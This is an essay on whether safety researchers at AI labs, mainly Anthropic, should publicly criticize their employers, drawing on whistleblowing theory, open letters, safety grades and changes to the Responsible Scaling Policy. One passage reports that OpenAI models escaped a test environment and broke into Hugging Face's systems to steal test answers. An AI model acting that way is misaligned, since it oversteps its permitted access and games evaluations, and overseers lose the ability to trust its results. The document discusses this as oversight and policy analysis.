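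Hajdin (2005), in *Employee Loyalty*, tested and rejected four versions of Duska's argument. But he put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks employees should be loyal, and he gave a separate reason to limit such loyalty: publicly traded companies can change radically. Anthropic is now one of these companies. An employee who gave her loyalty to a small private firm run by people she knew may find in a few years that she is loyal to a quite different company.

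Duska's conclusion would help a researcher who felt like a traitor for writing her draft, but it would not persuade one who already agreed that she owed the company nothing and kept quiet because she thought a weaker Anthropic would be bad for the world. To change the second researcher's mind, a critic has to show that staying silent is itself harmful or wrong.

### Promises that only insiders can check

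AI companies have made most of their safety promises voluntarily. A company faces few consequences for breaking such a promise unless somebody finds out, and for many of the promises, only its employees could find out. If those employees keep quiet to protect the company, the promise no longer constrains it much. Outsiders who call the lab safer because of the promise would have no way of knowing this.

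Outsiders can at least check how a lab's published commitments change. In November 2025 a critic of Anthropic published a long forum post, addressed largely to the company's staff, which argued that its leaders were untrustworthy and that employees should demand answers from them. Some of its firmest evidence came from comparing successive versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2023 version, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could pause training. Later versions dropped this commitment, and the list of changes didn't mention the removal. Anthropic also promised in the October 2023 version to define its tests for one level of danger before it trained models at the level below. It removed that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the removal only in the notes to the next version, which gave the wrong date for the change. Someone outside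 the company had already noticed the removal by then.

Anyone could have found these changes by carefully comparing the two documents. But no published document would show that a team hadn't finished a test before a release unless someone on the team had written it down. The post quoted unnamed people familiar with the leadership's thinking as saying that the letter of the policy had little to do with how leaders made decisions. Readers had no way to check this, but an employee willing to be named could have confirmed or denied it.

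The post listed questions for staff to put to themselves, to Amodei and to the board, including whether the leaders would draw employees' attention to the promises they dropped, how the company would learn that making AI safe was harder than it had hoped, and what it would then do. It also asked employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. The post argued that each change of policy came with a sensible explanation, but the changes kept making the company less constrained, whereas leaders who were simply learning as they went would sometimes have ended up stricter. This test is fair but not conclusive, because a company writes its first promises when it knows least, and it might have consistently overestimated what it could deliver.

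Readers disagreed sharply about whether the post was fair. One researcher, formerly at OpenAI, thought it was written more to lower trust in Anthropic than to work out what was going on there. (He disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.) He argued that good criticism states a standard and measures the company against it, whereas calling a company "untrustworthy" leaves the comparison unclear. For instance, the post claimed that Anthropic had become about as focused on commercial products as its competitors, but it didn't compare how many staff, how much computing power or how much of the executives' time each company gave to them. The author answered that a plain verdict on a complicated organization can still be accurate, and asked for specific errors. At least one turned up, a remark that the post had quoted as an Anthropic employee's but that was someone else's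 recollection of a conversation. The author deleted it and apologized.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team replied that he had a lot of non-public information pointing in very different directions. He accused several of the people cited of having lied about the company before, and said he kept a written list of things that would make him resign in protest. Another reader objected that comments like this gave outsiders nothing to evaluate and amounted to asking them to trust his judgment. The employee may well have been right about the facts, but outsiders can't see non-public evidence for or against a company, so his reply didn't help them judge it.

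Exposing broken promises can also discourage companies from making promises. A lab that has never promised to finish a test can't be caught breaking that promise, so a careful lab whose staff publicize every lapse may decide to promise less. The public loses little when a lab withdraws a promise whose breach nobody would ever have reported, but it would be a real loss if a lab that was keeping most of its promises weakened them to avoid embarrassment. Staff could limit the damage by reporting serious breaches and letting trivial ones go.

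### Lending a good name

The September 2025 forum post that the Google DeepMind researcher rejected asked lab staff who would prefer a ban on superintelligence to say so. It also asked those with influence to make sure their lab would let employees speak without retaliation, and to disclose publicly if they failed. Everyone else who worries about AI was asked to praise lab staff who speak out and be deeply suspicious of the motives of those who don't.

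The post's two authors argued that an international ban is possible only if people know that others want one, and that they can't know this while the best-informed people keep quiet. They also thought that working at a lab gradually changes people. Carrying on seems reasonable at each stage, until someone who came to change the company is telling himself that a worse person would replace him if he left. Finally, they argued that silence protects people who joined for the money or the interesting work, because outsiders can't tell them apart from those who joined for the mission. An employee who speaks up at some risk to herself gives outsiders a reason to believe in her motives.

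One author described having the same conversation with several friends at labs. He would say that calling for a rule to bind every company was more loyal than nagging one's own company to accept a burden alone. The friend would agree with the logic but say that his colleagues would react badly anyway and might get him fired.

A call for a ban applies to every lab, so it isn't criticism of the speaker's employer. But the argument that silence helps a company applies to both. In the discussion below the post, another critic of the labs argued that companies use alignment research as a main excuse for continuing dangerous work, because people hear alignment researchers being cheerful on podcasts and assume that the scientists have things under control. By this argument, the researcher with the deleted draft helps her lab every time she appears in public as one of its respected safety staff,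 even with the work she objects to.

*Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that failing to report a wrong can by itself make someone complicit in it. Its example is a person who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing his students and doesn't report it. That case is clearer than the researcher's because the harassment has identifiable victims and the witness told nobody, while the researcher told her manager. Her public silence counts as complicity only if she also owed an objection to people outside the company.

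The DeepMind researcher doubted that staff like him give companies much credibility. He argued that policymakers can't easily tell alignment research from ordinary work on making products follow instructions, so a company whose worried researchers all resigned could still point to plenty of people who seemed to be working on safety. He also thought audiences should assume that anyone speaking for a large company is holding something back. He may be right about policymakers, but he is less convincing about potential recruits, who know which researchers work where and may join because of a respected name. The concern about giving a company credibility therefore applies most to well-known staff, and very little to a junior engineer unknown outside the company.

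The request to be suspicious of silent staff drew the most hostile replies. One reader called it a threat. One of the authors replied that people can respect whomever they like, and compared it to thinking less of someone who takes all the pizza at a conference. Another reader warned that if speaking out became the norm, people would face pressure to say more than they believed. Such a norm would also defeat part of the authors' purpose, which was for outsiders to be able to trust statements from lab staff because the staff had something to lose by making them. If speaking out won staff praise from their friends, their statements would be weaker evidence of what they thought.

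### Two theories of whistleblowing

Philosophers who write about whistleblowing have long disagreed about whether it is justified mainly by the harm it prevents. The business ethicist Richard De George thought it was. In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee reproduces De George's rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations who believe a product is unsafe. They may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. A later version, quoted in The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*, also covers harm from a company's policy.

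Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that this account doesn't fit the facts. Some famous whistleblowers exposed wrongs that had done no obvious harm, and others spoke too late to prevent any. For example, the engineer Roger Boisjoly testified to the commission investigating the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when the crew were already dead. Davis thought that most whistleblowers are deeply involved in what they reveal, and that their duty comes from this complicity.

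Davis's theory applies to people who voluntarily joined a legitimate organization. Such a person must reveal what she learned through her work there if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organization is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. She doesn't have to show that speaking will succeed. Defenders of the older account answer that Davis misread both it and the cases, including Challenger.

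The two theories give different answers to an employee of the safer lab who sees a broken promise but no crime. Suppose the researcher's company had published a policy of finishing her test before any release, and no law required it. De George's first condition is a problem because she can't say that the model will do serious harm when the test was meant to find that out. He wrote his rule for products with known defects, and it gives little guidance on a small chance of enormous harm. If she counts that chance as serious, she still has to take her concern past her manager to the board before she may publish. Even then, she would have no duty to publish unless she had documents she could show and strong evidence that a post would work, and she probably has neither.

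For Davis, it matters that she ran the test. The announcement misled readers about her team's work, so her own results helped create the false impression. If misleading the public about safety testing is a serious wrong, she has a duty to correct it, even if the model turns out to be harmless and nobody reads her post. An engineer elsewhere in the company who had only heard about the test would have no such duty, or a much weaker one. Davis's theory depends mostly on what counts as "serious." A company that finished the test two days late after saying it was on time has also broken a promise, but hardly anyone would think its staff had to make that public.

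The researcher stays silent because she fears that a post would harm the public by helping worse labs, a reason neither theory addresses directly. De George wanted to spare companies needless disruption, and Davis wanted to keep employees from taking part in wrongdoing. De George's approach can account for her fear, since anyone who justifies disclosure by the harm it prevents should also count the harm it causes. Davis's theory has much more difficulty accounting for it, because other companies' faults don't make her any less involved in a misleading announcement.

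Someone who judges acts only by their results will say that Davis would have her avoid doing wrong herself even if that left everyone else worse off. His defenders can reply that "the other labs are worse" would excuse almost anything the best lab did. The disagreement is deep, but it may matter less in her case than it first appears, because Davis's theory would require little of her. She could first ask the company to correct its announcement, and if it did, she would no longer be helping to mislead anyone. If it refused, she could publish a post, which would only need to state that the test was unfinished.

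### Whether anyone will listen

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in 2025 that blunt statements are received better than people who hold back often assume. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

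Soares also counted the responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. The responses suggest that a frank warning can win over outsiders, but they also show how reluctant people in the industry were to be associated with one.

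Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, disagreed about why it failed. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because politicians who heard that AI might kill everyone, and then saw a bill asking for annual reports, would suspect another motive. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both views. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but pointed out that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

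Soares was writing about warnings, and his endorsers weren't being asked to criticize their own employers. We therefore can't infer much from his evidence about how a lab's managers or rivals would react to the researcher's post. But it suggests that the general public might find her less strange than she expects.

The researcher who had left OpenAI gave some support to the idea that staff overestimate the danger to themselves. He remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly while he worked there, even when he hardly minded whether he stayed, and in hindsight he could often find nothing concrete behind it. He suggested that employees look for something to say that they could not justly be fired for, because firing them would then expose the company. If an employee posted confidential test results, the company could point to the agreement she had broken. It would be much harder to justify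 firing her if she wrote only that she disagreed with the decision to release the model.

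## The case for staying and criticizing within stated limits

Some safety researchers stay in their jobs, say openly where they disagree with the company, and settle beforehand what they will and won't discuss. An employee might say in public that she disagreed with a release, for example, but keep the test results to herself. Fair terms are much harder to agree on in the middle of a dispute, when the company wants less said and the employee is already angry. If she also publishes the terms, readers can tell which of her silences come from the agreement.

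### The terms Joe Carlsmith agreed

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at the funder Open Philanthropy since 2019, mostly on the risks of advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described what he and the company had agreed about his public writing. He needs Anthropic's approval for anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications team informally updated on what he is planning. He added that if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

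Carlsmith used this freedom in March 2026, when he published a long essay on restraining AI development, with a note that he worked at Anthropic but was not speaking for it.

Carlsmith's terms give him the least freedom on the subjects he knows most about. A well-read outsider could write about AI policy, but only someone on the team could write that a test was unfinished. The researcher's deleted draft was about her own work, so under the same terms she would have needed the company's approval to post it. If the company refused, it would risk her resigning and saying why, but if she accepted the refusal, nobody outside would hear of it.

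Many recruits could not get such terms. Carlsmith had a long public record when he negotiated his. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, spent well over twenty hours talking to people there, from the co-founders to junior researchers, before he joined. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) was confident that Anthropic would let him work on the safety problems he cared about, but admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

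### What he said about the company

Carlsmith criticized Anthropic by name on five matters, mostly in conditional terms. If the company had promised early investors not to push the frontier and then broken the promise, he thought this was bad and a reason to expect less of its other safety commitments. But he also thought it had taken costly steps to hold back, and he distinguished breaking a promise from benefiting from a sincere reluctance that did not last. He had not studied the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy in detail and found it plausible that they were reasonable, though he took them as evidence that no one should rely much on voluntary policies. He had heard that the staff were prone to groupthink and overrated how far the company would put safety before profit, and he planned to judge this once he worked there. He said without conditions that Anthropic's researchers had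 helped to speed up AI capabilities and that its former secret non-disparagement agreements were wrong.

He wrote all this before he started the job, when he had no inside information to protect and no colleagues there to offend. It is therefore better evidence of what a respected outsider can say while accepting a job than of what the same person will say after three years in it.

Carlsmith's harshest judgment applied to every lab. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at ten percent or more, and he thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find. With luck, controlling a superintelligence would not require major scientific advances. Otherwise, weaker AI systems would have to make those advances very quickly, even though they might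 be unreliable or working against the people using them. Carlsmith thought a wiser world would not allow any of the companies to go ahead. He still thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

Carlsmith criticized every AI company, so a reader who accepted all of his criticism would have no reason to prefer one of Anthropic's rivals. This let him be blunter about the whole industry than most employees would dare to be about a single release.

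He also wrote that he would not consider himself obliged to defend Anthropic's conduct or to speak out every time he disagreed with it. His praise of the company is more believable because he doesn't feel bound to defend it. The limit on criticism is practical, since publicizing every disagreement with a large employer would leave little time for anything else. Together, though, the two positions make his silence hard to interpret. If Anthropic broke a promise and he wrote nothing, he might approve, not know, or have decided that it wasn't worth a post. Michael Davis's theory of whistleblowing would give him less room to stay silent, because it requires people to speak out when their own work contributes to a serious wrong.

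Carlsmith thought he might have been more vocal than Anthropic about the danger of losing control of AI, but in a footnote he gave a reason for caution. If people find the company's technical views on this danger unusually credible because it leads the industry, he wrote, it should "spend its 'crying danger' points wisely." He was discussing the company's warnings, but an employee could apply the same reasoning to her own criticism. That reasoning makes sense for uncertain alarms, because people trust someone less after a false one, but much less sense for plain statements of fact. If the researcher wrote that a test was unfinished, and it was, people would probably be more willing to believe her next time. Someone who keeps saving her credibility for a more serious occasion is also well on her way into Thomson's effectiveness trap.

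Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. One harm he listed was the effect on "people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic in particular." He did not explain how this would happen, but as more of the field joins one company, more of the people still outside have friends there or hope to work there, which may make them reluctant to criticize it. He accepted that he was adding to the problem. This counts against the whole policy of staying and criticizing, since the public loses an independent critic each time someone joins on good terms and becomes an internal one.

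### What readers objected to

Commenting on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Greg Colbourn wrote that the post read as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic," although Carlsmith had concluded the opposite. He thought Carlsmith was straining to justify taking the job. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who was inclined to side with Carlsmith, answered that the two simply disagreed about which considerations were stronger.

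Chappell was right that there is no contradiction in listing the reasons against a decision and then making it. Publishing the list also lets other people check the reasoning. Colbourn's follow-up was harder to answer. He thought Carlsmith had ignored the option of working for an international treaty to restrain all the labs, and that Carlsmith might have been very good at it. Carlsmith had written that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he declined to explain his thinking on that question, so readers couldn't judge the comparison that mattered most to his choice.

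A reader on another forum raised the objection about money. Carlsmith had promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. The reader thought this was not enough, because someone whose work bears on whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose huge sums by finding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he decided to accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and security and for his family. He said he would reconsider if his role or influence changed.

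Another Anthropic employee, who had legally pledged half their shares to charity, thought shares distorted people's judgment far less than friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job did. The employee could not remember thinking about the share price when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to be doubtful.

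Another commenter thought that how shares affect a critic's credibility depends on the audience. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is in a company's interest, so they trust a critic with no stake in it. Colleagues may listen more closely to someone who will lose money alongside them. Jacob Coxon gave up his stake by resigning two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." A critic who stays usually cannot say that, but she can at least disclose what she owns.

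### Letters that staff of several labs sign

Carlsmith's approach takes time and a reputation, and many employees have neither, but signing a joint letter takes only a minute. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who guessed that his colleagues seldom wrote in public because it was exhausting, signed one in July 2026, as did Carlsmith and Coxon.

When staff of several labs sign the same text, it gives customers and job applicants no reason to move from one of those labs to another. The loss of lead in the formula for deciding whether to speak falls almost to zero, so it hardly matters how much safer the signer believes her own lab to be. She also has less reason to fear annoying her colleagues if many of them have signed. A small loss remains because labs whose staff don't sign could still gain. Some signers had this worry about China.

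Employees at each lab can also learn from a joint letter what employees at the others think. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter accusing the government of playing their companies off against each other. They argued that this pressure could work only if staff at each company didn't know where the others stood, and they meant the letter to tell them, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The Anthropic employee who would probably have quit if enough people at other labs had felt the same way lacked this information.

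Two letters show how differently the device can work. The 13 people behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2024 letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff and former staff, wanted four commitments from AI companies:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money people have already earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
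- to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

In return, the signers accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, staff should try it first. Only five of the 13 still worked at a lab they were writing about. Four were at OpenAI and withheld their names. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had once worked at Anthropic, but no current Anthropic employee signed.

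"Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026, drew a far larger group. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and counted 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not ask any company to slow down now.

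Anthropic staff were also the most likely to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a calculation that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the headcounts came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's staff may worry more than others, or they may have felt freer to sign because Amodei and several co-founders had.

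Neither group criticized an employer by name, but most of the 2024 signers came from OpenAI, so readers could easily guess whose confidentiality agreements they mainly meant. They also accused AI companies in general of having strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The 2026 signers blamed competitive pressure and the lack of tools for coordinating. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, which made it safer to sign but weaker evidence of what staff would say against their employer's wishes. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous.

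Three names appear on both lists. Nanda was still at Google, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed in 2024 as former OpenAI employees, were now at Anthropic.

### What a joint letter leaves out

Shortly before the letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that threshold until it had better controls, but had not confirmed whether the models had reached it. The letter doesn't mention any of this, so readers learned that hundreds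 of OpenAI employees were worried about the pace of AI, but not whether any of them thought the company was keeping its pledge.

The researcher with the deleted draft could have signed the same letter with a clear conscience, and still no one would have known about her unfinished test.

The wording was also weaker than many signers' views. Nate Soares, who went through the letter clause by clause, was glad it existed but called it "softpedaling." He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse, they would not begin a joint statement by saying that it could make commutes better. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's version, but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop."

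Signers could add comments, and 70 of the first 1,134 did. Some went much further than the letter. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development." But only one of the 70 criticized their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Since signers were free to criticize their companies in these comments, the letter's joint wording can't be the only thing that held them back.

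One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought employee letters work when they pressure managers, as when OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return, and doubted that this one would move the US government. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters were very useful because they give politicians cover to act. Both could be right. A broad letter may do more to support a law that binds every lab than to fix a fault at one of them, because no manager has to answer for that fault when staff of four companies complain about all four at once.

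### Timetables, conditions and comparisons

An employee who doesn't trust herself to judge each incident fairly can decide in advance when she will speak. In the summer or autumn of 2026, the blogger lovkush suggested two versions of this idea to an Anthropic capabilities researcher at a house party. The first was for lab staff to publish their red lines, the things an AI system or the company could do that would make them leave. The researcher expected a "checkbox exercise" in which people copied a standard statement with no consequences. lovkush then suggested a short public statement every six months from each person, saying they had reflected on the risks and benefits and decided to stay or go. People could copy that too, but lovkush guessed that most would not post it without reflecting first.

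A timetable makes a statement less alarming, because nobody reads a regular January post as a sign that something has just gone wrong. It also makes silence informative, because readers would notice a missing July post. And it keeps an employee from putting off an objection indefinitely while she waits for a better moment. But outsiders learn nothing about a company's conduct from "I have decided to stay." A yearly list of the decisions she disagreed with would be more useful to them, though the communications team would be less likely to approve it.

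Carlini joined Anthropic for one year, after which he would re-evaluate, and advised readers, "Never trust a company completely." He also said he would reconsider if he saw evidence that AI might match people at nearly everything within a few years. When he left DeepMind, he said publicly that its leaders had made it hard to publish security research, but he gave the details only to colleagues because he saw no compelling public interest in them. Outsiders therefore learned of the problem in general terms but could not check his claim.

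Conditions written in advance are meant to counter the gradual change in outlook that critics say comes from working at a lab. One forum commenter suggested setting yellow lines, at which a person would seriously consider leaving, and red lines, at which they would leave. A condition can also commit someone to speaking out instead of leaving. When she joined, the researcher could have written that she would say so publicly if the company released a model before finishing the tests its own policy required. She would then have had to justify to herself why she was deleting the draft.

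A private list of conditions, like the one kept by the member of Anthropic's alignment team, may restrain its author, but outsiders can't check it. They can check published conditions, though the company can also see from them how far it can go. Writing good conditions is harder. Michael Dickens asked Carlsmith what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race, a possibility Carlsmith had raised. One of Carlsmith's new colleagues, speaking only for himself, had partially answered a similar question in an interview. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would want to know whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act or only make them laugh. Nobody can settle that years ahead, so an employee's conditions will probably work best if they cover things she can observe directly,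 such as a skipped test or a misleading announcement.

Critics can also compare their lab with its rivals in the same statement as their criticism. Coxon told an interviewer that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He feared that competition would push even a careful company into taking greater risks. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, replied to him publicly, and that Marks, who made clear he was posting in a personal capacity, referred to failures at "multiple developers."

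By including a comparison like Coxon's, a critic tells fair-minded readers not to take the criticism as a reason to prefer a rival. Hostile readers can still quote the criticism without the comparison, though this is harder if both are in the same sentence. The comparison can also soften the criticism too much, because a company can happily quote an employee who says that it made a mistake but is still the best. The comparison must also be true. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas an employee who has worked at only one lab knows the others mainly through what they publish and what their former employees say.

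## Whether staff can tell that their lab is safer

Someone who has worked at only one lab has to judge the others from outside, as independent graders do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compared nine AI companies. The institute's staff gathered public documents and companies' questionnaire answers up to June 3, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3) to F (0). They used fixed standards, so a company couldn't get a good grade merely by being better than the others.

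Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66, which is a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, though the institute gives it a C+ in one sentence of its text. Meta had 1.32, and xAI failed with 0.65.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
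| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |

The grades support the belief that Anthropic is the safer lab, and it also came first in the previous edition. But an employee deciding whether to criticize it publicly also needs to know how much safer it is. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points, slightly more than the step from a C to a C+, and led xAI by 2.01. How much safety would be lost if Anthropic fell behind therefore depends heavily on which rival would gain. When Anthropic broke with the Pentagon, OpenAI, the rival with the closest grade, announced a deal within hours. An employee who thinks of xAI as the competition will probably overestimate the harm her criticism could do.

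The overall grade also combines domains that matter to her argument with domains that matter less. Anthropic's biggest lead over OpenAI was in governance (company structure and whistleblower protection). In existential safety (strategy for avoiding catastrophe and research on controlling AI), both got a D+, and members of the panel called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate." Good governance may well make a catastrophe less likely, but someone who stays silent to help prevent one should notice that her lab's lead was smallest in the domains that deal with it most directly.

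The index relies mainly on what companies disclose, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document. Two of the indicators under information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which a careful company might decline to do. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a gap of 0.38 is larger than the disagreement among the experts.

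*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported a narrower test in which the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held under attack, while attackers broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

### Why the edge depends on how hard the problem is

No one can convert a lab's safety grade into a percentage-point change in the risk of catastrophe. Even a perfect measure of how careful each lab is would not be enough, because how much care reduces the risk depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. He writes that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those methods. A careful lab's advantage would also shrink if safety turned out to be easy, because a fairly careless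 lab would manage it too.

How much safer a careful lab is depends on how hard the safety problem is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that any leading lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the problem is easy and a 90% chance if it is very hard. Care makes a difference only in the middle case, where the safer lab has a 10% chance and its rival has a 20% chance. Someone who thinks the three cases are equally likely should estimate the safer lab's advantage at about 3.3 percentage points. Someone who gives the middle case only a 10% chance should estimate it at 1 point, even though both people agree about how careful the two labs are.

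Many people who join a lab for safety reasons do so because they think making AI safe is very hard. The harder they think it is, the less they should expect to gain from their own lab being ahead, unless the lab would use its lead to slow down or stop.

### The promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, which gave outsiders a reason to expect that it would pause. On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, the company introduced a third version without that commitment. An employee could have found evidence that week both for and against the belief that her lab was safer.

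Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it will strive to advance but will not necessarily follow alone. One is security strong enough to keep a hostile government from stealing a model. But Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund write that under the old policy Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them, while under the new one it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

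Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. First, the overall risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research and less responsible companies could take the lead. Second, the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

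People dispute how much Anthropic gave up, because the old promise had an exception. In the first version, a footnote let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but that it had been easy to get the impression it was binding itself to them. Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, which for some presumably included taking a job at Anthropic.

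Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they came to favor it after studying it more closely. They saw three options for a company that couldn't make a model safe enough in time. It could pause and fall behind, invoke the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little to the danger, or drop the promise, explain why, and disclose more. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without disclosing more. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first, which gives some support to the idea of a race to the top but also means that more companies could follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments.

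If Williams and Freund are right about the pause, employees who treated the promise as strong evidence that Anthropic was safer were giving it too much weight all along. The company deserves credit for being honest about this, but employees still don't have the strong evidence they thought they had.

The company's reasoning is also partly circular. The pause commitment was one reason to believe that Anthropic was the safer lab. Anthropic then dropped it, arguing that a less responsible lab might otherwise take the lead, which assumes that Anthropic is the safer lab. Each step can be sensible, and the assumption may be true. But if a company keeps citing its relative safety to justify giving up the evidence for it, the belief that it is safer will end up resting mostly on trust.

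According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, so the comparison between the labs may hardly have changed even though all of them became less constrained. The institute advised Anthropic to reverse its change. By July 8, the policy was at Version 3.4.

### What staff can see

The new policy gives employees some information that graders lack. Every three to six months Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models, including those it uses only internally, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. Staff with ordinary clearance get the full report, while outsiders may get a redacted one. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. And they see how their colleagues behave when a deadline conflicts with a test, which no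 index measures.

Inside knowledge helps employees judge Anthropic, but to know whether it is safer, they have to compare it with other labs. An employee sees the hurried meetings and abandoned plans at her own lab, but only the published policies and scandals of the others. This could bias her either way. She might judge her lab too harshly because she knows its faults in detail, or too favorably because she knows the reasons for them and hears about other labs' faults only through headlines.

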